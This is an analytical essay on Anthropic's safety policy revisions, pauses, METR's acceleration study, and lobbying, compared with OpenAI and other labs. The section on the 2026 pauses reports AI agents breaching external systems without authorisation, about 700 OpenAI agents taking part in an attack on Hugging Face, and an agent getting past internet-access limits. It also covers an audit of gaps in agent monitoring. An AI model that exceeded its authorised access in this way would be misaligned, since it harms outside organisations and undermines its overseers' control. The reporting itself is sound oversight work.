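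Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the promise in practice, but concluded that it had still broken promises people relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. Another critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Some had denied that the company ever promised to stay behind the frontier, and told him to hold it to the RSP instead. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always allowed for escape clauses and relied on eventual regulation, though he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

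The critics have better evidence about the promise to pause than they do in the dispute over releases, because Anthropic had published the words "public commitment". It had also published the escape clause, but in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct people who thought the promise was firm.

The change weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, bringing them closer to its rivals', but did not lower the safeguards already in place. The company openly gave competition as the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' help. Both labs therefore faced some of the same pressure.

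### Revisions from April to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it clarified that it could still pause even where the policy did not require it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other cases. In April, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes strengthen oversight but do not restore the old promise.

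Other revisions raised a threshold or narrowed access to information. In February, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since May, the model must be able to replace scarce world-leading specialists for a well-resourced team, so a model that gives such a team a great deal of help without replacing those specialists may fall below the threshold. In July, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

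The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. Anthropic introduced one in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one covered a dramatic acceleration of progress. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said it was becoming harder to be confident. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 and kept only an acceleration threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

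Since July, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also crosses if the overall speed of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible and substantial cause, and there are signs of further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold improvement a year, or ninefold together. Doubling that speed would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

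Anthropic measures the doubling against past progress, so a slowdown elsewhere can hide the effect of automation. Suppose that progress without AI help fell to threefold a year and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but Anthropic would not count this as doubling because the overall pace had stayed the same. It argues that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue. This aim is coherent, but it allows AI systems to do a very large share of the research before the strictest promises apply. People also dispute whether any model has crossed the threshold.

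Anthropic has since moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and said no incident had prompted the decision. So a company can delay a model without having promised to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general halt to AI development, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy proposal on the speed of research.

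### How the frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covered how each company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability at which it would pause development.

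In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35%, OpenAI had 33% and Google DeepMind had 20%. The two-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to show much difference, especially when graders have to judge how well a text meets each criterion. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more than its framework requires, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

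The frameworks still differ in what they cover. OpenAI's April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version includes the same risks and adds harmful manipulation. Anthropic's July 2026 version has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it contains the most detailed duty to report on the risks of all the company's models together, and it gives trustees outside management a role in the process.

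The companies also differ on when they would stop. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, subject to its escape clause. Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023, but by July 2026 it promised to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if all its closest rivals had contained the risk. Anthropic's written promise to stop had become less strict than OpenAI's was in 2025.

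## The pauses of 2026 and the speed of internal development

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers reached external computer systems without authorisation during tests. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work as a result, which allows an unusually direct comparison of how the two labs handled the same kind of failure.

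OpenAI had the larger incident. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Neither company noticed promptly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet after that, but it did let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, publish their own findings. Anthropic's announcement looks more voluntary, although news of the attack had just given every lab a reason to check its records.

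### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The details in the table come from the companies' posts and from press reports.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
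| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date |
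| Autumn | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | From November to January |

The August pauses set the labs back fairly little. If computing power for training grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a lab that stopped all training for two weeks would fall to about 94% of its rival's level. OpenAI stopped only part of its training and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic's pause was also partial. Neither company has said how much money it lost.

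OpenAI's second pause covered much more. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents involving American government websites. Days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had expected to sell the model within weeks, but gave that up at least for a time.

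That pause seems to have ended, at least in part. According to *AI #196*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. It could hardly have tested and sold them while all tool use by its most capable models was still on hold. The release does not establish when OpenAI lifted the pause or which safeguards it had added, but it suggests that shelving the earlier model left OpenAI with no upgrade to sell for less than two months.

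OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic in direct response to the incidents, probably mostly because its incidents were larger. Hundreds of its agents had attacked another company, and another failure followed after OpenAI had tightened its controls. A lab with incidents that serious has more to repair and more public anger to answer, whatever its founders believed. The longer pause is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI is now the more careful company, though it also does not fit the expectation that Anthropic would stop first and for longest.

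Anthropic's two-month delay to its next model could be its most expensive step. The company said no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a repair after an accident would be. How much the delay slows Anthropic depends on how the company uses its researchers and computers in the meantime.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two rounds of pauses, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then speed up the work further.

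Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their organisations, developers would coordinate on the speed of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he supported giving evaluators access similar to an employee's.

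The unilateral step demands much less of a company than the other two. An evaluator can embarrass a company or find a fault that delays a release, but the company can keep working at full speed while it is being evaluated. Anthropic made the harder commitment, an actual slowdown, depend on others, as it had in its rewritten safety framework. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

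By late November OpenAI had taken a small step towards coordination. thezvi reports that it published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text in the first stage of training. OpenAI asked other labs, including Anthropic, to do the same and suggested using the figures to track the industry's pace. Anthropic had promised to release its own proposal about pace in January.

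### What METR found inside Anthropic

While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR was measuring the pace of development at his company, Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), says the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

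METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| How METR estimated the speed | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
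| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had earlier made in two. METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers' models were included. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

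The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. thezvi notes that an earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised it to 1.9. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October. At least one run therefore ended around the time of Amodei's essay or after it, although Anthropic may have planned it long before.

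METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. Staff told METR that Claude mostly assisted them and did not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop the acceleration within a year, though its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

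Staff who used the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That number deserves little weight, since people are bad at answering such survey questions, as METR (2026) warned in a review of an earlier Anthropic report. The test scores are better evidence, but they cover well-specified tasks, and a model can improve quickly at those without becoming equally useful for work with no clear right answer.

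### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR said the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its full report ran to about 100 pages. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks among the removed material. Outsiders can partly check the rise in test scores, but they mostly have to trust METR for the 80% figure.

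Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied the same day. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprints, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other labs how to go faster.

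McCandlish's safety argument is reasonable, since a method that doubles the speed of AI research would be dangerous to give to every developer. But an ordinary company would keep the same method secret to protect its profits, so the redactions reveal little about Anthropic's motives. Publishing a figure for total progress is also less dangerous, because it reveals much less than a description of the techniques behind it. Later that month, OpenAI decided it could publish one such figure about its own training.

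METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have helped to answer the sceptics. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. OpenAI's superalignment team complained of a shortage of compute for safety work, and a lab that devotes an unusually large share to safety could use the figure to prove it. Anthropic may have had a practical reason for dropping the check, but without the result nobody outside the company can tell whether it is such a lab.

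### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which imposes extra duties when the overall pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible and substantial cause. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet sped up progress by a factor of two, but it was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

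METR compared the two versions in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

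The difference between the two versions matters because Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with Risk Reports. "Less than two" and "1.97, perhaps more" are both accurate, but they give readers very different ideas of how close the figure was to two. METR had found problems before, in its May review of Anthropic's February report. It accepted that the risk was very low but judged the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR caught these faults because Anthropic let it see unpublished material.

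The day after METR's study appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. She reasoned that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause, which is the policy's criterion.

She also worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Anthropic's own example of the threshold makes the steps easier to follow:

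1. Doubling the speed of progress turns a ninefold yearly improvement into an 81-fold one. If computing power still brings only threefold, algorithms have to bring 27-fold instead of threefold.
2. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before.
3. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally and the supply of computing power does not speed up, labour has to become about 3², or nine, times as productive.

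Cotra was uncertain how much faster algorithms must improve, so she gave a range of roughly four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. The argument depends heavily on how labour and experiments combine. If experiments matter more than her model assumes, researchers would need an even larger boost to double the pace, and the doubling would be less plausible.

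The case that the threshold was crossed also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, and warned that the company's early progress might have been unusually slow. The policy uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.6 times.

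Five days after the study appeared, Anthropic itself settled the formal question by saying that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

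The policy allows this, because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Acting on a forecast is reasonable, since test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much faster they would make its work. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that the model had probably not met the threshold. This is compatible with the prospectus, which assesses the company's direction rather than a single model.

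Meeting the threshold triggers the policy's security and monitoring work and more thorough tests of the models' aims, but it does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explains that Anthropic planned to have specific protections in place by this point, but in the November filing it said it was still "evaluating the implications". McCandlish had promised a report on the company's pace, its position under the policy and new safety measures. As of 12 November Anthropic had not published it, and Zinner found no announcement of the threshold decision outside the prospectus.

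### A slowdown in words, a measurement in practice

Sceptics can read these events as a sign that Anthropic has converged with its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down while Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly by using AI to do the research he was worried about. Anthropic kept the methods secret and did not promise to slow down alone. A profit-seeking firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model could do the same if it expected its rival to keep racing, so Amodei's call does not by itself show that Anthropic is unusual.

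METR's figures are a weaker test of hypocrisy than they look, though. The models it measured in October mostly resulted from decisions made before the essay, and a lab cannot change the speed of a year's research in a few weeks. Progress during 2027 will be a fairer test, especially if Anthropic keeps to its January date for the next training run and its rivals do not wait.

On the other reading, inviting the measurement shows a lasting difference. McCandlish said Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in 2026, well before Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators and separately from it. The company let outsiders interview its researchers and see scores for unreleased models, and METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk. Those conclusions appeared in the month of Anthropic's stock market listing, when the company had a strong reason to avoid bad news. The invitation therefore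 carried more risk for Anthropic than a statement of values would, which makes it stronger evidence of a difference.

Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI also let METR and Redwood spend three weeks looking for gaps in how it monitors its own agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses and that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems. In the autumn, Anthropic added much deeper access on one subject, the speed of its own research. If OpenAI and Google now allow an equally thorough study, Anthropic's example will have helped to raise the general standard.

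The threshold decision is harder to credit to Anthropic's principles. The policy counts an expected doubling, so once Anthropic forecast one, it had to treat the threshold as met. The decision also came days after METR's study had made the opposite position difficult to defend, and companies that sell shares in the United States must tell investors about serious risks. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders acknowledged in a letter to those investors that developing AI safely might mean slowing the growth of its capabilities. Shareholders who buy after reading the letter will have less reason to complain if Anthropic does slow down, but the letter leaves that decision to the company.

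## Lobbying, legislation and election spending

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it did not want to stop while its rivals carried on. A law would bind every lab, which is why Williams and Freund thought the company should have campaigned harder for regulation. Supporting a law is weaker evidence of unusual values than keeping a strict rule that rivals don't follow, because rivals would have to obey the law too. The evidence is stronger when the law would impose a real burden on the lab, or when supporting it angers people the lab depends on.

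The table gives four companies' positions on the main American measures. "Trade group" means an association linked to the company took the position, and a dash means the company's position is unclear.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | **Changed:** no support without amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Critical, and lobbied against it |
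| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | **Changed:** no public position, then welcomed it once signed | Trade group opposed | **Changed:** no public position, then welcomed it once signed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | **Changed:** voiced concerns, then supported the rewritten version | Supported the rewritten version | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | – | – |
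| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | – | Endorsed after both had passed | – | – |
| Federal override of state AI laws | Only with a strong federal law | **Changed:** in favour, then only after Congress adopts the states' rules | Favoured federal rules over state ones | In favour |

Many of the entries up to 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The institute campaigns for strict AI rules, but its comparison also records where companies took no public position. Google and Meta often let trade groups oppose regulation for them. For example, three trade groups on Meta's side opposed the RAISE Act, so the company did not have to defend that position under its own name.

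### What Anthropic wanted to change in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, much like the labs' own safety frameworks, and test whether the models could cause a catastrophe. The bill would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred.

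In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that it did not support the bill as written. It offered its support in return for a long list of changes, including these:

- Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The company would decide what the protocol contained.
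- After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and was liable.
- California would not create the Frontier Model Division, a new agency that was to issue guidance and oversee auditors.
- Whistleblower protections would cover only direct employees who reported false statements or breaches of the protocol.
- Companies would have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.
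- Cloud providers would not have to check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of computing power.

Lawmakers accepted some of this in August. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but kept mandatory audits, the cloud rules and the wider whistleblower protections. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He did not formally endorse the bill.

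OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day. OpenAI proposed no amendments because it mainly objected to a state regulating frontier models at all. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* cites a committee analysis that listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended and Meta as having "concerns". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

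Anthropic arguably weakened SB 1047 by shifting its focus from preventing disasters to punishing them. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, yet it wanted to rely mainly on liability, which deters least where the damage is greatest. Under Anthropic's version, a developer could also have published a poor plan and followed it without penalty unless serious harm occurred or was imminent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who backed the bill, doubted that companies would follow even their own procedures when money and reputation were at stake.

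In its defence, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first attempt to apply it to a product still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic later admitted to late and incomplete tests, which makes this argument more believable. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models could have written bad practices into law. Anthropic also argued that side issues, such as a rule on uniform pricing for computing power, had turned people against the bill without improving safety.

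Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic asked for a weaker bill than Wiener's, and the changes it won did not prevent a veto. Anthropic was not solely responsible for those changes, since Wiener had said publicly in July that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. But Anthropic also proposed that developers share liability for catastrophes that other people cause with their models. That would have exposed Anthropic to enormous claims, and OpenAI offered nothing comparable in its letter. The episode is moderately good evidence of a difference between the two companies, though Anthropic was less committed to strong regulation than its reputation suggested.

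### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal override

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents, with fines for breaking their published commitments. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

SB 53 resembled Anthropic's proposals of the year before. It left the content of the frameworks to the companies and gave them 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested. A working group that Newsom set up also shaped the bill, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote the terms. The law left out liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its plan. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices". SB 53 has this weakness,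 because a company can avoid a fine by promising less in its framework.

Anthropic endorsed the law, arguing that without such legislation, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Less than six months later, with the law in force, it cited competition as a reason for dropping its own promise to pause. Anthropic had predicted the pressure correctly, but the law did not stop the company from yielding to it.

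OpenAI's role in SB 53 is disputed. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to an agreement, so it might have had to do little more. Government Technology counted OpenAI and Meta among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that after the signing OpenAI said it was pleased and Meta called the law "a positive step", while trade groups that included some of these companies had asked for a veto. A year later OpenAI claimed to have supported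 SB 53, but it would be more accurate to say that it tried to soften California's rules and accepted them once they were law.

In New York, Anthropic objected to the RAISE Act. The bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, found its key definitions too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies". Some people who worry about AI risk accused him of misrepresenting a bill they had helped to improve.

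Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace the bill's text with California's wording, and legislators negotiated a few stronger provisions back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the lighter version and saw a benefit in two large states having similar laws.

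Anthropic differed more from its rivals on whether the federal government should override state AI rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Amodei called the plan "too blunt", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* described his company as an opponent of the president's legislation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. OpenAI, Google and Meta kept pressing the federal government to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

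Anthropic's later preference for federal rules departed less from its defence of the states than the Future of Life Institute thought. Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that the federal government might be the best regulator in theory but would probably act too late, and in 2025 he accepted that a national transparency standard could replace state laws. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law with independent safety tests. Anthropic had objected to binding standards in 2024 because the field was immature, but had suggested that they might make sense in two or three years, and its 2026 proposal came within that period.

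### Chip exports and open-weight models

Anthropic also wants the United States to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei praised the Trump administration's restrictions in 2025 while opposing its plan for state laws. The safety argument is that fewer chips would slow Chinese developers and give American ones more time to be careful, though this helps only if the American labs use their lead to slow down.

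Anthropic's language on China makes this harder to trust. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a congressional committee that the United States "can win the race to build powerful AI", but added that winning would not be enough without safety. A company that describes development as a race against an authoritarian rival gives politicians a reason to reject any slowdown. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has also criticised a recent Anthropic paper on competition with China for unfounded assumptions about how soon transformative AI will arrive and how fast its capabilities will spread.

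Anthropic split most clearly from its rivals over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In the summer of 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Amodei answered that he had never called for a ban and considered less capable open models "a public good". He still wanted tighter controls on dangerous capabilities and on chips for authoritarian governments.

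Developers cannot recall an open-weight model or reliably keep safeguards on it, so a company worried about misuse has a good reason to hesitate before signing the letter. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since it sells access to closed models and free alternatives take away its customers. OpenAI and Google sell closed models too, but they signed. Both have also released open-weight models, so they had something to gain from the letter. Anthropic's refusal is better evidence that it differs from its rivals than its endorsement of SB 53, because refusing lost it goodwill among developers and officials, and no rival did the same. The refusal doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its sales, because it served both.

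### The charge that regulation serves Anthropic's business

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means using rules to keep out competitors. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Amodei responded by listing the company's work with the administration and repeating his call for a national standard. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a related complaint that SB 53 risked squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the biggest companies.

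Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 gives the critics some support. The company said the bill would formalise what it and other frontier labs already did, so the law added little to its costs. A company that has already paid for safety testing gains when its competitors must pay for it too, whatever its reasons for testing.

The accusation is weaker when it comes to start-ups, because SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore mainly binds Anthropic and its direct competitors. It is also unclear whether a firm seeking only profit would have opposed the president on state laws, because the government is a large customer and can take Anthropic's models off the market, as the restrictions of June 2026 showed. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company that February in a separate dispute over military use.

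Anthropic has also been less welcoming when regulators scrutinized its own products. Axios points out that the company had proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release, but disputed how serious a flaw that officials found in its models was. A company can want inspections and still disagree with a particular inspector, but an agency of the kind Anthropic proposed would sometimes overrule the company in such disputes.

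### Two political funds in the 2026 elections

OpenAI and Anthropic spent fairly little on routine lobbying at first. In federal disclosure filings, OpenAI reported spending about $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported about $720,000, up from $280,000. The 2026 elections involved far larger sums. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races, took opposite sides on AI regulation.

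| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

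The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Anthropic gave company money, while the Brockmans gave their own. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says that both firms stress their independence from the committees, and that Lehane was reportedly involved in conceiving Leading the Future. Lehane has said he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". The fund's views cannot be taken as OpenAI's official policy, but OpenAI's president helped to pay for a campaign against rules that the company was beginning to endorse. Public First's cause is built on transparency, but as of June, millions of dollars of its money had come from donors whose names were not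 public.

Anthropic's gift of about $40 million is large by political standards, but small relative to the company's sales. At the $47 billion a year it reported in May 2026, Anthropic takes in that much in about seven and a half hours. The money alone is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice, and the hostility it drew from powerful people probably hurt the company more.

Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent about $1.1 million per candidate, compared with about $3.7 million at Public First. The two groups' most expensive direct contest was a June Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to oppose him, and he lost. In November, however, voters elected Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote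 Colorado's AI law, both with help from Public First.

These results are weak evidence of which fund persuaded voters. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely withdrew from general-election races, and that Democrats won widely amid anger at technology companies and data centres. Candidates also did not always agree with the groups that spent money on them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

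The victory over Bores also damaged the fund, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a second planned gift of $25 million. If researchers simply chose labs according to how worried they were, the most worried would all have left for Anthropic, and Brockman would have faced much less resistance.

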